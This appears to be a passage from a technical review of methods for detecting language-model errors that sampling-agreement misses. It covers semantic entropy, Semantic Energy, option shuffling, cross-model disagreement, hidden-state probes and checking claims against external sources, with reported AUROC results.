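In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 over thirty combinations of model and task, even with every kind of error included. A classifier trained on hidden states had a mean of 0.687, although it could in principle detect repeated errors too. They infer that arbitrary errors were a major part of all errors. The inference is reasonable for those models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, but the classifier may simply have been weak.

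Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate such averages. They propose measuring how many errors a method catches while raising a false alarm on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This test would be much harder and would need a lot of data, because even a thousand correct answers would allow no false alarms. They also consider the objection that a good uncertainty score should reflect the model's own confidence, even when its answer is wrong. They reply that a score meant to prevent harm has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already judge these scores by AUROC against correctness. That seems right for deployed systems. Their argument shows that agreement among sampled answers can't detect an error the model makes consistently, but it doesn't show that agreement is useless as a predictor.

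### Looking again at the same model

Ma and colleagues try to recover information that softmax discards. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so raw scores of 12 and 10 for two tokens give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as 22 and 20. If the raw scores tend to be higher on subjects the model saw often in training, their overall level could reveal unfamiliar questions even when the model assigns one token a high probability.

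Their score, Semantic Energy, first groups the *N* sampled answers by meaning. With *aᵢₜ* for the raw score of token *t* in answer *i*, and *nᵢ* for the answer's length, the uncertainty of a cluster *C* is

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} a_{it}$$

On questions where all the sampled answers fall in one cluster, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Semantic Energy scored between 0.589 and 0.667 on these questions, across two models and two question sets. On the full question sets, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy.

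The gain on unanimous answers is small, and Ma and colleagues don't test whether raw scores beat average NLL, an obvious baseline that also varies between unanimous answers. They acknowledge that training doesn't directly set the level of the raw scores, so any link with familiarity is a side effect of how the network is initialised and regularised. The method also needs the raw scores, which can't be recovered from the log-probabilities that an API returns.

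For multiple-choice questions, an easier check is to shuffle the options. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 chose the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and the mini model did so for 35%. Some of the agreement between samples must therefore have come from the models favoring certain positions. Shuffling exposes that kind of false confidence, but a model that strongly favors a wrong answer will still pick it wherever it appears.

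### Asking a second model

When one model repeats a wrong answer, another model often doesn't. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score that needs only the text of the answers. They compute the average difference in meaning between a model's answers and those of several other models, then subtract the average difference among the model's own answers. The score is the disagreement that the model's own variation doesn't explain. Their total uncertainty adds the model's own variation back to this score, so it equals the average difference from the other models.

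Suppose a model always answers "Sydney", while three of four other models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney". If the difference between two answers is 0 when they name the same city and 1 otherwise, the model's own variation is 0 and its total uncertainty is 0.75. A model that always answered "Canberra" would get the same 0.75 if three of the other four said "Sydney". The score therefore shows that the models disagree, but not which answer is correct.

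The main experiments replaced ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. The average AUROC rose on all ten datasets, by as much as 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works best when a question has one correct answer. In summarization, for example, good models can write different summaries without any of them being wrong.

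The second model should also answer questions on which the first model's sampled answers all agree. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) proposes saving computation by consulting another model only when self-consistency is in a middle range. That rule would leave the answer unchecked when every sample is "Sydney". Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models separated right from wrong answers best when a model's own answers varied least.

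Models from different companies can still make the same error. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with the 38% expected if their wrong choices were unrelated. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be due to chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, though faulty answer keys may explain some of those.

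These results are consistent with the 9.6% Tan and colleagues report. Their figure includes questions that the second model answered correctly, while Ding's covers only questions that both models got wrong. Four-option questions also leave just three wrong answers to choose from. Still, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Learning from graded answers

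In Tan and colleagues' test, probes detected self-consistent errors better than any other signal that used only one model. Probes need graded answers and access to hidden states. Their score fell from 0.81 to 0.75 on a different set of questions, which shows that they partly learn features of the training set. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that their classifier got worse when the test questions differed from the training questions.

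Tan and colleagues improved the probes by adding a second model. This model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe uses its hidden states to judge the answer. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones. Reading one answer takes the second model much less computation than sampling ten of its own.

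Much of the benefit can come from using a stronger second model. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone reached 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight on the original probe was zero. But a smaller second model can also help. Combining the original probe with one on Llama 3.2 3B raised the AUROC to 0.845.

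### Checking against sources

Chen and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single claims and checking each one against evidence from outside the model. A search engine or database can check a fact, and a proof checker such as Lean can check a logical step. An encyclopaedia entry would show that "Sydney" is wrong, however many times the model repeated it.

They report no experiment on how many repeated errors checking claims against a source would catch, so its benefit can't be compared with the AUROC gains from a second model or a probe. The check also depends on finding a reliable source and reading it correctly. If the same language model judges whether the source supports its claim, its original mistake may affect that judgement too. Checking every claim is slow, but checking only those with low agreement would miss the unanimous errors. A random sample of unanimous answers should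 therefore be checked as well, which would also help estimate how often such answers are wrong.
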